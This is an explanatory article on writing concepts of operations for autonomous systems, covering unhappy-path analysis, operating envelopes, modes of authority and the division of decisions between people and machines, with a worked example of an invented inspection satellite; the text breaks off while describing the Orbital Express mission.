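# Concepts of operations and unhappy-path analysis for systems with autonomous decision-making

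## What a concept of operations is and why autonomy changes it

A concept of operations, or ConOps, is a document that describes who will use a system, where and under what conditions they will use it, and for what purpose. It is written from the users' point of view and leaves out the engineering, which later documents cover. Armed forces and space agencies write them routinely. When part of the system makes its own decisions, the document is harder to write, because the machine will encounter situations that a human operator would have known how to handle without instructions.

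Suppose a space agency wants a small satellite that can fly up to another satellite and photograph it, perhaps to find out why the other one has gone silent. A first ConOps for this inspection satellite might fill a page. Ground controllers pick a target, and the satellite flies to it, circles it while taking pictures, sends the pictures home and backs away. The page doesn't mention thrusters, lenses or software, and anyone involved can read it and object to it.

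### Who writes it, who reads it and when

In its guide to the document, the engineers' association IEEE (1998) listed the readers as the user, the buyer, the developer, and the people responsible for training, facilities, staffing and maintenance. Because most of these readers are not software engineers, Fairley and Thayer (1997), in *The concept of operations*, recommended narrative prose in the users' own vocabulary. Users can ask for "fast response" and leave the engineers to turn that into a number of seconds.

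Fairley and Thayer were concerned that a system could pass every functional test and still be of little use to the people who wanted it. This could happen under the usual process, in which the developer studied what the users needed, wrote a technical specification, and had the users confirm that it was right. Users often could not follow the specification, which listed functions and performance figures but included almost nothing about how anyone would work with the finished system.

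Ideally the users write the ConOps, but they may not know what current technology can do. Developers know that, and buyers know the budget and the politics, so either may write it instead, provided the users approve the result. NASA's *Stakeholder Expectations Definition*, a chapter of the agency's systems engineering handbook, gives the task to the technical team. The team writes the document in the earliest study phase, before the requirements are settled, and asks the stakeholders to sign it. It then becomes the baseline, the agreed version that nobody may change without approval.

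A ConOps can still be useful when it is written late. The future users of the Hubble Space Telescope could not agree on what it had to do, and several attempts at a requirements specification failed. According to Fairley and Thayer, a ConOps written in 1983, after those attempts, brought the users to a common view from which engineers could derive detailed requirements.

### Two documents with one name

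The concept of operations (ConOps) has both military and engineering roots. Since 1905, US Army doctrine has covered how commanders convey their intentions to subordinates, and the concept of operations helps turn a commander's decision into something others can carry out. Fairley and Thayer trace the later engineering document to a 1980 report by Lano at the contractor TRW, and then to 1985, when a US military software standard first called for an "Operational Concept Document". A 1988 revision merged that document into a larger design document. Many projects neglected the subject as a result, and NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration wrote their own versions to make up for this. The next military standard, in the mid-1990s, restored the separate document. In 2011 an international standard replaced the IEEE guide. NASA (2025) still lists the ConOps among its standard products and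 explains how to build it with a systems modelling language.

The commander's version describes an operation. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) defines it as a clear and concise statement of the course of action a commander has chosen to accomplish a given mission. It sets out in phases how forces will deploy, act and stay supplied. The commander approves it and sends it to the next higher commander. Once that commander approves it, the staff can complete the operation plan, which has the same structure but more detail.

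An engineer's ConOps describes a system over its whole life and for any number of missions. For the inspection satellite, the engineers would write theirs years before launch to cover every inspection the satellite might make, while the commander's would cover one inspection of one target in a particular week. The commander's plan still depends on the engineers' assumptions. If the engineers assumed that targets stay on a steady orbit, a commander who sends the satellite to inspect one that manoeuvres is using it for something it wasn't designed to do, and may not know it.

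Even engineers use the names inconsistently. Halligan, in *Systems Engineering FAQ*, blames the IEEE guide for applying the label "concept of operations" to what others had long called an operational concept description. Reference works still try to distinguish the two terms. The US standards institute's glossary entry, NIST's *operational concept*, uses that term for a specific system or set of systems and "concept of operations" for an organisation's broader intent. SEBoK's *Concept of Operations (ConOps) (glossary)* (2025), from an online reference work for systems engineers, also uses the organisational definition and calls the other term "slightly different", which is accurate but not very helpful. In practice, readers have to check what a given document describes. Autonomy causes the most trouble in the engineers' description of a system, because designers build from it and testers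 test against it.

### Happy and unhappy paths

A parent asks a neighbour to pick up a child from school at half past three. On the happy path, the neighbour arrives, the child comes out and they drive home. Any other sequence of events is an unhappy path. The car may not start, traffic may delay the neighbour until four, a burst pipe may have closed the school at noon, or the parent may have given the wrong time.

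Engineers call the happy path "nominal" and unhappy paths "off-nominal". NASA's *Concept of Operations Annotated Outline* lists four kinds of off-nominal condition: failures, low performance, unexpected environmental conditions and operator errors. The neighbour's afternoon has one of each. An unhappy path can still end well, since the neighbour can ring the parent and the teacher can keep the child in the classroom, but it requires something the happy path didn't, in this case a telephone number. NASA wants off-nominal scenarios in a concept of operations because they reveal capabilities and safeguards that the system would otherwise lack.

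People can find many unhappy paths by going through the happy path slowly. Fairley and Thayer have the writers walk through each normal scenario with its users, ask about unusual conditions and start a new scenario wherever the sequence could branch. On the inspection satellite's page, the step "flies to it" could branch in several ways. The target may be tumbling, glare may blind the camera, or the ground station may lose contact halfway through the approach. NASA asks only for *known* off-nominal situations. The qualifier matters because nobody can write a scenario for a problem they haven't thought of.

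### Automatic, autonomous and AI-based components

People use "automatic" and "autonomous" loosely, but a ConOps must use them precisely. Frakes, Melbourne and colleagues (2025) distinguish them with examples in *Artificial Intelligence and the Space Enterprise*. An automatic component, such as a factory arm or the equipment that broadcast pictures from early weather satellites, performs a preprogrammed action in response to a stimulus. An autonomous component works with some independence from human control in less predictable surroundings. Their example is a robot that finds its way around obstacles to a target and can do it again when the obstacles have moved.

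Artificial intelligence is a family of techniques that can be present with or without autonomy. A program that helps an analyst reach a decision may use AI while the analyst does all the deciding. A satellite that uses trained models on board to work out which data to send down first has both AI and autonomy. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes autonomy as the delegation of a task to a machine and AI as a means of getting the task done. A system can also be autonomous without machine learning (software that learns its behaviour from data).

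Definitions of AI differ. Frakes and colleagues say their robot lacks AI because it does not learn from what it meets, whereas the Department of Defense also counts complex hand-written rules as AI and might well include the same robot. This difference matters little for a ConOps, where the useful test is whether a component chooses among actions without a person choosing each one. On the inspection satellite, a heater that switches on at a set temperature is automatic. Software on the ground that marks possible damage in the photographs for an engineer to examine uses AI but is not autonomous. The software that picks the route around the target is autonomous, whether its makers trained it or wrote it line by line, and it is the part that the ConOps must address.

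### Where the person stands

The Department of Defense distinguishes three levels of human involvement when a task is delegated to a machine. With a human *in* the loop, the machine recommends an action and a person must approve or reject it. A human *on* the loop watches the machine work and steps in when something looks wrong. With the human *out of* the loop, the machine decides and acts with no oversight. Researchers have developed finer scales of automation, but these three levels are enough to understand most documents.

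The amount of human control can change while a system is operating. In one of the guidebook's examples, a driverless vehicle navigates clear roads without oversight. When it detects a construction crew ahead, it pulls over and signals a control room, and a remote operator steers it through the single open lane before it resumes driving on its own. The handovers need as much care as the driving, and testers have to try the case in which the vehicle signals the control room and nobody responds.

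The inspection satellite would move between the arrangements in much the same way. A controller might only watch while the satellite is still fifty kilometres from the target, but have to approve each step of the last few hundred metres. If the radio link drops, a controller who was on the loop is now out of the loop, even if the ConOps still describes them as on it.

Military writers often describe decision-making as an observe-orient-decide-act loop, in which one takes in signals, interprets them using knowledge of the world and the mission, chooses an action, carries it out and begins again. An autonomous system has to run this loop without a person in continuous control, and an error at one stage, such as a noisy sensor reading, can grow in later stages.

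### What people supply without being told

The neighbour who finds the school shut will look for the child, ring the parent, and refuse to hand the child to a stranger who offers to help. The parent was right to leave these instructions out, because the neighbour would do all of this without being told.

The Department of Defense observes that traditional ConOps documents record what humans need to know but leave many concepts and assumptions unstated, because "humans can be relied on to infer them correctly without explicit reference". An autonomous system can't be relied on to do the same, so its ConOps has to state this information explicitly.

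Military doctrine shows that organisations rely heavily and deliberately on such inference. Under what NATO calls mission command, senior commanders set the intent and leave the execution to their subordinates. A subordinate who sees an opportunity may go beyond the assigned mission, and even replace the tasks in the order, to achieve the higher commander's intent. That intent can also call for restraint, such as letting a fleeing enemy escape because protecting the population matters more. A 1993 US Army manual, quoted by Armchair General, makes the commander's intent a guide for subordinates "even when the plan and concept of operations no longer apply". The people who write these documents therefore expect them to stop applying at some point, and count on training and shared purpose to guide subordinates when that happens.

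Software can't use judgement in situations the concept of operations doesn't cover unless somebody builds in that ability. It still does whatever its code or training produces. The Department of Defense notes that responsibility for safety therefore moves from the user to the designer, developer and tester. They have to make judgements, perhaps years in advance, that an operator would have made on the spot, and they may not notice that those judgements are needed.

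Writing everything down is not a simple remedy, as an example in the guidebook shows. A team of systems engineers wants a robot arm to avoid objects in its workspace while it picks up a tool. They write that the arm shall not contact objects and that it shall grasp the tool. A tool is an object, so the arm cannot satisfy both requirements. They could list the objects to avoid, but no list covers everything that could turn up in the workspace, and the arm would be allowed to hit anything not listed. If they keep adding detail, they eventually dictate every movement and leave the autonomy nothing to decide. If they instead omit the matter as untestable, the designer has to guess what they wanted.

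The same behaviour is often right in one situation and wrong in another. The Department of Defense therefore concludes that a complete specification must state which actions the machine can take and when each is or is not correct. But the department also acknowledges in the same section that nobody can know the details of every scenario in advance. A reasonable way to handle both points is to specify the limits within which the machine may choose and what it must do once outside them, rather than try to list every situation. The robot arm is an illustration, and the guidebook does not count the projects that failed this way, so the claim rests on the experience of the testers and engineers behind it. The claim seems sound in principle, but how often the gap in specifications does real damage is unclear.

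Some modern software is fairly good at guessing what people meant. This weakens the claim that machines never fill gaps, but it does less to weaken the case for writing information down. The Department of Defense wants the information made explicit for both the designer of the machine's behaviour and the people who test it. Testers need it however capable the machine is, because they cannot judge whether a guess is right without a written rule.

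The instruction on the inspection satellite's page is to fly to the target and circle it. A human pilot would also keep enough fuel to get away, avoid firing a thruster straight at the target's solar panels, and stop on noticing that this was the wrong satellite, though none of that is on the page. A complete specification has to define who may act, including whether the software may begin the final approach or must wait for a controller. It also has to set limits, such as how close and how fast the satellite may fly and how much fuel it must keep in reserve, and list assumptions, such as that the target will not manoeuvre and that the drawings of it are accurate. Finally, it has to define what the satellite does when it reaches a limit or an assumption turns out to be false, because a satellite that switches itself off ten metres from its target may keep drifting towards it.

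## What the document has to contain

Standards bodies disagree on the document's name but largely agree on its contents. IEEE's outline has two central chapters with almost the same headings, one on how people do the job now and one on the proposed system, and a chapter between them that justifies the change. Later chapters cover step-by-step scenarios, the effects on the organisations involved, and the drawbacks and rejected alternatives. NASA leaves out the chapter on the present system and adds one on the physical environment and another on risks.

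The second edition of ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2018), the international standard that replaced the IEEE guide, covers the subject in two annexes. The annex on the "system operational concept" is normative, meaning it binds anyone who claims to follow the standard. The annex on an organisation's "concept of operations" is only advice. A ConOps for a single system therefore falls under the binding annex, whatever its title.

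Neither IEEE's outline nor NASA's has a heading for autonomy, so writers have to cover it in the existing sections. This changes some of them a good deal.

### Purpose and users

IEEE asks writers to explain what is wrong with the present arrangement, rank each proposed change as essential, desirable or optional, and record the changes they considered and rejected, with reasons. When part of the system is autonomous, writers also need to justify having a machine make the decision. A long radio delay is a good reason, and recording it lets someone reconsider the choice if the delay goes away.

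The chapter on the present system is often the only place where anyone describes what the current operators actually do, but it is easy to neglect when the new system will be very different. IEEE asks for the operators' informal dealings with each other as well as the formal ones, so the chapter could record much of what they do without being told.

IEEE sorts users by role, so a person with two roles appears twice. Maintainers and trainers count as users, and a separate entry covers people who influence the system without interacting with it, such as executives. An autonomous component usually takes over part of a role, and the document has to specify who does the rest. If software steers the inspection satellite, the controller who would have steered it watches, approves and interprets instead, which requires different training and perhaps a different person.

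### The environment and the operating envelope

For each condition the system may meet, such as heat, radiation or wind, NASA asks whether the system must operate normally, keep going with degraded performance, or merely survive. These questions are about equipment, but an autonomous component also raises the question of whether it may make decisions in that condition. For example, a camera in strong glare may produce pictures that an engineer can still interpret but that mislead the software.

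The document has to state the operating envelope, which is the range of conditions within which the autonomous component may act. This range is usually narrower than what the hardware can withstand. Besides weather, it covers conditions such as how much fuel remains, how the target is behaving and how long ago the last instruction arrived. A limit is of little use unless the system or a person can tell when the system has crossed it, so a limit such as "good visibility" needs a stated method of measurement.

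European aviation regulators already ask for something similar. In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act and opened them to comment for three months, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). EASA's guidance on machine learning rests on a ConOps, an operational domain and a narrower operational design domain for the AI component, according to *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations* (2025). The two domains are in effect operating envelopes at different levels. EASA's slides on the proposal still mention an objective that covers the "acceptability of ConOps", so the requirement seems to have carried over from the guidance to the draft rules. A 2026 EASA paper for a meeting of aviation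 authorities also calls for evidence that a system performs safely within its "declared operational domain". *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds "only limited guidance" on turning assumptions about operations into material for the AI component. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to add the framework to the rules for each area of aviation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open for consultation*.

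The University of York's *Defining the operating environment* gives a worked example of an envelope. It comes from the ACTIONS project, which designed a mission in which a satellite detects wildfires by itself and reports them. Besides space, the project team included in the satellite's environment the ground stations, whose positions determine how often the satellite can send data, and the services through which people receive the data. Those services usually drive a mission's goals.

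The team limited the requirements to daytime detection over Oregon, with alerts for emergency services and image products for commercial customers. This scope guided the choice of data for training and testing the detector. For simulation, the team narrowed the scope to one strip of Oregon on one day in September.

Once the scope was settled, the team could name the hazards for the emergency service. The satellite might report a fire too late for crews to contain it, or send crews to a place with no fire while a real one burned elsewhere. Neither hazard involves damage to the satellite. A more sensitive detector would make late reports less likely but false alarms more likely, so somebody has to choose a balance, and the fire service knows best how much harm each error does. The team also suggested off-nominal conditions to consider, including a degraded sensor, a fault in the computing hardware,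 and images of a kind that rarely appeared in the training data.

The example's requirements leave the time of year undefined, although the same guidance warns that features look different across the seasons. A real ConOps would have to close this gap, because a successful simulation would only show how the detector performs on one September day, while the stated envelope includes January. The example also limits the detector to daytime, so a lack of alerts at night doesn't mean there is no fire, and the ConOps needs to make this clear to the fire service.

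### Modes and the authority to act in each

IEEE's examples of modes include regular, degraded, maintenance, training, emergency, peacetime and wartime, and NASA adds modes for testing and disposal. For each mode, the document must state what an autonomous component may do without asking, what needs permission, who can give that permission, and what the component does if nobody answers. It must also state who can change the mode, because otherwise a component that may not act in one mode could switch to another that lets it act.

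IEEE considers degraded, backup and emergency modes especially important. In these modes, the component is also likely to have the worst information, and people are likely to have the least time. The writers have to decide in advance whether the software keeps all, some or none of its authority if, for example, one of two cameras fails. A sentence such as "the operator remains in control at all times" doesn't settle this, because it doesn't specify an action or a mode.

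Operational policies need similar work. IEEE uses the term for management decisions that limit people's choices but leave them some discretion. A controller can follow the policy "Do not approach other satellites unnecessarily" by judging what is necessary. If software will apply the policy, the writers must either define "necessary" or reserve that judgement for a person.

### Scenarios with more than one acceptable ending

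A scenario describes step by step how the system and its users should behave in a given set of circumstances. IEEE expects most scenarios to have several versions, including normal operation, heavy load, an exception and degraded operation, with more detail where the risk is greater. A scenario can also show what the system should not do. NASA suggests labelling each scenario so that engineers can trace requirements back to it. The document should also include failure scenarios, which engineers have systematic methods for finding.

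Autonomy complicates this part because a scenario can have many acceptable outcomes. Controllers send a conventional spacecraft a fixed list of commands, predict the result and compare the prediction with the data that comes back, so a mismatch suggests a fault. A spacecraft that plans for itself receives goals instead, and a mismatch may only mean that it changed its plan after detecting something of interest.

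*Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft* (Castano, Vaquero and colleagues, 2022) examines how teams at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) could operate autonomous spacecraft. Its example is an invented mission to Neptune and its moon Triton, where radio signals take hours to arrive, the link carries little data and each close pass is short. The spacecraft also has no easy way to wait for help, because it cannot stop during a flyby as a lander in trouble usually can.

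The eight scenarios include both opportunities and faults. In one, the spacecraft is mapping Triton when its software detects a plume erupting from the surface. The software changes the plan to photograph the plume while losing as little of the map as possible. In another, the camera resets halfway through the mapping, and the software rearranges the remaining pictures to fit the time left. In a third, power use rises unexpectedly during an engine burn, so the fault software interrupts a minor observation and the spacecraft retries it later.

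Before each pass, scientists and engineers enter their goals, rank them, and define how they will measure progress. They also enter uncertainties, such as the chance of a camera fault. Castano and colleagues note that missions do not currently write down how goals relate to one another, because teams work that out in discussion. The spacecraft isn't part of that discussion, so the team has to write the ranking down. A quick simulation then shows the most likely result, and thousands of slower ones show the range of possible results. The team adjusts the goals until it can accept that range, then sends them to the spacecraft. An autonomy engineer, a new position, oversees the merging of changes and is responsible for the behaviour of the autonomous software as a whole.

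When data returns, engineers look for the group of predictions that matches it best. They also have to work out why the software made its choices, but the narrow radio link that made autonomy attractive limits the evidence the craft can send home. If the craft reports no plumes, there may be none, or the detector's threshold may be too high. The images that could show which is true may be too large to send. Castano and colleagues propose estimating the missing information from models of the spacecraft, its surroundings and its software.

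Six people, two of them from the research team, tried the process over three days using mock-up screens that a facilitator operated. The researchers introduced a camera reset that left the spacecraft able to photograph only the lower-priority target. The participants generally completed their tasks, but one scientist objected that the detailed simulations came too late. Without them, the team could have argued for a month about which of three observations to drop, although there was a 2% chance of getting all three. Another scientist's observation fell from almost certain to 70% likely when a colleague's goal was added to the plan, and the group began discussing ways to relax the plan without using autonomy.

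The trial was small and used mock-ups and a single simple scenario, so it can't establish that the process would work on a real mission, and the researchers call the findings preliminary. The study is more useful for showing what to add to a ConOps. If the craft will plan for itself, the scenarios need ranked goals and a range of acceptable outcomes, and the document has to specify what evidence the craft will send back to explain its choices.

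Someone must also be available to interpret that evidence years later. NASA's section on support covers repairs, upgrades, how staff will choose and send commands, and how long the design team will stay involved. An upgrade to autonomous software can change its behaviour, so the support plan should specify who checks that the operating envelope still holds before the new version takes control.

### How requirements for behaviour go wrong

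Engineers still have to turn the ConOps into requirements that a designer can build from and a tester can check. The Department of Defense finds this manageable for hardware, power and communications, but often not for autonomous behaviour. The requirements for the robot arm that had to avoid objects yet grasp a tool were either contradictory or too vague to build from. The department attributes the contradictions to systems engineers who lack expertise in autonomy.

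It recommends two practices. The first is operational modelling, which the team does before writing the requirements. They describe the tasks the system must do and draw them as storyboards, much as software developers do, then check the drawings and the assumptions in them with operators. They also break each task into specific behaviours and set out the steps the system shares with other equipment. For the arm, a storyboard would show the hand closing on the tool, and an operator would probably notice that a rule against touching objects couldn't be right.

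The second practice is to write specifications that state what the system must achieve, and prescribe the method only if the method itself matters. People often describe how they do a job now without noticing that a machine could do it better another way. The specifications should also say which decisions belong to the autonomous system, ask for no more capability than the job needs, and use measurable goals where possible. Engineers check the specifications for contradictions and record the operating constraints they have assumed, which starts an assumption register. They also separate the duties of the autonomous software from those of any monitor that can overrule it and those of the fault-handling software.

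Applied to the arm, this advice might produce a specification like the following, which is an illustration and does not come from the guidebook:

- The arm shall pick up the tool named in the task and shall not press on anything else with more than a stated force.
- The software chooses the path and the speed, but a person chooses the tool.
- A separate monitor stops the arm if it exceeds the force limit.
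- The design assumes that nobody enters the workspace while the arm is moving.

The first line lets the arm grasp the tool and also covers objects that nobody thought to list. The designer still has a problem to solve, and a tester can measure the result.

The department offers no measurements of how much either practice helps. It does list drawbacks, including the time needed to build the models and to update them whenever requirements change. Some goals are also hard to express in numbers. The more basic problem is that both practices depend on expertise. The models can be wrong if the experts are wrong or unavailable, and good specifications need people who understand autonomous behaviour. A lack of such people caused much of the trouble in the first place, and a project without them will probably not fix its requirements by adopting a better template.

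### The inspection satellite's happy path

The inspection satellite and its figures are invented for this example. The satellite approaches its target in stages, with hold points at 1 kilometre and 100 metres, where it waits for permission to continue. It must always stay more than 30 metres from the target. It approaches at 0.05 metres per second, and controllers can communicate with it for 10 minutes in each 95-minute orbit.

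Its operating envelope might require a target that isn't tumbling, working cameras and enough fuel to get away. A first statement of authority could look like this:

| Mode | The software may | A controller must |
|---|---|---|
| Travelling to 1 kilometre | Choose the route | Choose the target |
| Waiting at a hold point | Correct its position or back away | Decide whether the approach continues |
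| Closing on the target | Steer, slow down, stop or back away | Have given permission at the last hold point |
| Circling and photographing | Choose the path and the pictures, outside 30 metres | Have approved the inspection |
| Degraded, such as after a camera failure | Stop closing or back away | Approve any new approach |

The happy path then runs as follows:

1. Controllers choose the target and send the satellite its orbit.
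2. The satellite flies to the 1-kilometre hold point and waits.
3. At the next contact the satellite sends pictures. A controller confirms that it has found the right target and that the target is steady, and permits the approach.
4. The satellite closes to the 100-metre hold point and waits again.
5. At the next contact a controller checks the satellite's position, fuel and cameras, and permits the final approach.
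6. The satellite moves in to 50 metres, then circles the target once while taking pictures.
7. It backs away to 1 kilometre and sends the pictures home over the next few contacts.
8. The controllers confirm that they have what they need, and the satellite leaves.

The satellite takes five hours to travel the 900 metres between the hold points. If it sets off during one contact, it will pass through three more on the way and arrive shortly after the last of them ends. It then has to wait more than an hour at 100 metres for the next contact, so the designers must make sure that it can hold its position there unattended.

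The final approach is shorter but harder to supervise. Moving from 100 metres to 50 takes nearly 17 minutes, and a contact lasts only 10. Even if the controller gives permission as soon as the contact begins, the satellite will be 70 metres from the target when the link drops. If it then failed to stop at 50 metres, it would reach the 30-metre limit about 13 minutes after losing contact, more than an hour before a controller could send another command.

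## Dividing decisions between people and machines

Role allocation is the written division of tasks and decisions between people and machines. The inspection satellite's table of modes is a small example. The software may back away from the target at any time but must wait for a controller before it approaches, and the table doesn't include the reason for this division. Researchers have looked for a principled way to make such divisions since the early 1950s. None of their methods fully solves the problem, and most of the later ones began as criticisms of earlier ones.

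### A list of who does what better

In a 1951 report on air traffic control for the US National Research Council, a group led by the psychologist Paul Fitts listed the relative strengths of people and machines. The group judged that people were better than the machines of the day at detecting faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, reasoning from cases to general rules, and exercising judgement. It judged that machines were better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly, repeating routine tasks, storing information briefly and then erasing it, calculating, and doing many things at once.

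A designer who uses the list breaks the job into tasks and assigns each to the person or the machine, whichever is better at it. On the inspection satellite, the machine fires thrusters every few seconds to hold position, and a person decides whether the object in the picture is the right satellite. The method is quick and still catches bad assignments, such as having someone stare at a steady dial for eight hours.

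The list is partly out of date because machines now recognise many patterns very well. A designer has to redo the comparison for each generation of technology, possibly more than once before a spacecraft is ready. The psychologist Nehemiah Jordan raised a more basic objection in 1963. He argued that once engineers can describe a human task precisely enough to compare it with a machine's, they can usually build a machine that does it better, so the comparison tends to favour the machine. He thought people and machines should complement each other instead of competing for tasks. The list also leaves out reasons other than skill for giving a decision to a person. For example, an agency may want a person to choose the target, however good the software is at choosing, because someone has to answer for sending a spacecraft towards another country's satellite.

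### Ten levels, then four stages

In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at MIT, published a ten-level scale of automation while working on remotely controlled undersea vehicles for the US Navy. Signals travel slowly through water and carry little data, so the vehicle had to do some of the work alone. The inspection satellite has the same problem. The wording below follows the revised version of the scale that most people now quote.

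| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help, so the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked |
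| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person |

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most for a ConOps because a satellite that receives no message stays where it is at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. The inspection satellite is out of contact for 85 minutes of every 95, so its hold points are level 5.

The scale gives a designer one number for several different things. Levels 2 to 4 are about advice, 5 and 6 about permission, and 7 to 9 about reporting. It also barely covers work other than choosing an action. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens therefore split a task into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting) and gave each its own level. In the satellite's profile for its final approach, automation is high at every stage except deciding, where it is in the middle. The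 cameras gather pictures automatically, software estimates how fast the target is turning, a controller decides whether to go in, and software does the flying.

They also proposed a procedure for choosing the levels. The designer picks a provisional level for each stage and considers how it would affect the operator's workload, awareness of the situation, vigilance and skills. The designer then revises the level based on the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision. They were fairly comfortable with heavy automation of the first two stages if it was reliable, but more cautious about the third where mistakes could cause serious harm.

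The stages are harder to separate in practice than on paper. Suppose the satellite takes two hundred pictures of its target but can send only five during a ten-minute contact. If software picks the five, its selection may already have determined whether the controller decides to approach, though the profile would still show a human decision.

### The case against levels

In a 2012 report on autonomy in US Department of Defense systems, the Defense Science Board, which advises the department, urged it to stop using levels of autonomy. The board objected mainly that levels focus attention on the computer, when the performance that matters comes from the computer and its supervisor working together. A machine also performs many functions at once, some delegated and some not, so it can be at several levels at the same time. The board considered debating definitions a waste of time and money.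 It wanted designers to state which functions and responsibilities belong to the human and which to the computer, to let that division vary with the phase of the mission and the rank of the person involved, and to make the trade-offs visible.

Sidney Dekker and David Woods had gone further in 2002. They called the assumption behind Fitts's list and its successors, that a machine can take over a task and leave the rest of the work unchanged, a myth. Handing over a task changes the remaining work and creates tasks that nobody could have listed because they didn't exist before. A controller who steers the satellite by hand learns from her own commands how it is drifting. Once software steers, she has to infer the drift from a display. She also has new jobs, such as entering the software's limits correctly and working out why it has stopped. Dekker and Woods wanted designers to ask how people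 and machines would work together, which meant showing people what the machine is doing and about to do, and making it easy to redirect.

NASA's Perseverance rover, on Mars since 2021, provides a good example of such leftover work. The rover measures how much its wheels are slipping by tracking features in its camera images. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes a 75-metre stretch near the highest point of the rover's route where the ground had so few visible features that the tracking failed 34 times, which was 42% of all such failures in the mission up to December 2025. The first two drives across it ended in faults. For the third, the human planners switched off the standard response to tracking failures and had the rover check only once every 20 metres that it was moving. They knew from the design specifications that it could free itself even after 20 metres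 of wheel-spinning, and the ground had been firm so far. The drive depended on people deciding when the rover's own protection was wrong and writing a substitute, a task nobody would have listed before launch.

### Why levels survive

Levels of automation remain in use because people need a brief way to state who makes a particular decision. Mica Endsley defended them on roughly these grounds in 2018, as a description of a choice that designers have to make anyway. The Perseverance rover's driving modes are in effect levels for a single function, avoiding hazards. In one mode the rover follows the path sent from Earth. In a second it checks the terrain as it drives and stops at an obstacle. In a third it finds its own way around the obstacle. A planner who picks a mode knows exactly what the rover may do.

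Calling a whole machine "autonomous" can obscure which decisions it makes. Maimone and colleagues write that over 90% of the rover's driving had been autonomous, but their breakdown by mode shows that it covered 75% of the distance finding its own way around obstacles and 23% following the path from Earth. The larger figure may rest on a broader meaning of "autonomous". A ConOps reader who saw only the 90% figure couldn't tell what the rover had been free to do.

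Some evidence also suggests that the degree of automation predicts how people will perform. Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments in 2014 and found that more automation generally improved results when it worked and worsened them when it failed. The losses were greatest once the machine went beyond analysing information and began selecting actions. This supports the four-stage model better than a single scale, and it gives designers a reason to examine the third stage most closely. It doesn't address Dekker and Woods's objection, because it doesn't show what the people in those experiments had to do differently.

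### Interdependence analysis

Interdependence analysis, which Matthew Johnson and colleagues published in 2014, takes these objections into account. The analyst still breaks the job into tasks, but for each task identifies what the person and the machine need from each other. This includes checking whether each can observe what the other is doing, predict what it will do next, and direct it if necessary.

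The tool is a table whose rows are tasks, broken down into the capacities each one requires, such as "see the kerb" or "recognise the customer". The columns show who might perform the task and who might support them, and the analyst colours each cell. For a performer, green means able to do it, yellow means able but not perfectly reliable, orange means some ability but not enough, and red means none. The analyst then traces the routes through the table by which the team could finish the job. A task with only one route is a weak point, because the team has no alternative if that route fails.

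*Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety* (Nagy and Miller, 2021) applies the method to a delivery robot, as a way of thinking about weapons. A truck carries two robots to a drop-off point, and from there they deliver packages to one or two recipients. The analysis specifies what the user approves, sees and can change, which a plain statement that a human supervises the robot would leave out. The user approves the choice of robots and the route. A screen shows the state each robot is in (observe) and where it plans to go next (predict). It also lets the user intervene (direct) by taking over the driving, checking the recipient's identity by eye, cancelling the delivery, or replacing the machine-learning method of recognising people with a conventional one.

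Nagy and Miller acknowledge that the colours are subjective, though they think the exercise makes analysts consider the interactions carefully. It probably does, but two analysts could still colour the same table differently and find different weak points.

Nagy and Miller's reason for using the method is more worrying. US military safety rules require a detailed code check for any software function rated as critical, and such a check is impractical for a complex machine-learning model. Adding human involvement lowers the rating, which removes the requirement. Nagy and Miller present this as a solution, but it works only if the person can catch the model's mistakes, and the project may have added the person precisely because nobody could inspect the model. An analyst who filled in the table honestly would colour the human's cell orange or red, exposing the problem, but a project that needs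 a green cell to pass its review has a strong incentive to colour it green.

### Who acts and who is answerable

In 2014, Karen Feigh and Amy Pritchett set several requirements for an effective allocation of functions between people and machines. Each party must be capable of each function it receives and of all its functions together, since tasks that are manageable separately can be too much in combination. The teamwork required must be reasonable, and the allocation must suit the way the work changes over time. Someone must also have designed it deliberately instead of giving people whatever the engineers couldn't automate.

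People often confuse authority, which is the power to take an action, with responsibility, which is being answerable for its outcome. To find mismatches between the two, the analyst writes beside every function who has authority and who has responsibility. Where these parties differ, the responsible party has to monitor the one that acts, and this monitoring is a new task that the original allocation doesn't show.

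An airliner descending towards an airport may be instructed to cross a certain point at a certain height. The flight computer has the authority because it controls the descent, but the captain has the responsibility, and so has to know the instruction, check that the computer has it too, and watch whether the aircraft will comply. If the computer takes over six functions on the same terms, the crew no longer has to perform them but has to monitor all six. This works well for the crew on a quiet flight, but much less well when air traffic control changes the instruction at the last minute and the crew has to reprogram the computer while monitoring the other five functions.

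Organisations don't hold machines answerable, so every decision they delegate to one creates a mismatch between the machine's authority and a person's responsibility. The mismatch isn't in itself a design error, but designers can use it to identify the monitoring each delegation requires. If the responsible person can't do that monitoring because they lack time, information or a radio link, the designer has to reduce the machine's authority or give the responsibility to someone better placed to carry it, often whoever approved the machine's rules.

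### Orbital Express and the authority to proceed

The inspection satellite's hold points have a real precedent. Orbital Express, a 2007 mission by DARPA, the US defence research agency, tested whether one satellite could service another without a person flying it. A servicing craft called ASTRO docked with a client called NEXTSat and transferred propellant and spare parts to it. In the early tests, ASTRO paused at set points until ground controllers sent an "authority to proceed". As the controllers came to trust the system, they required these approvals less often.

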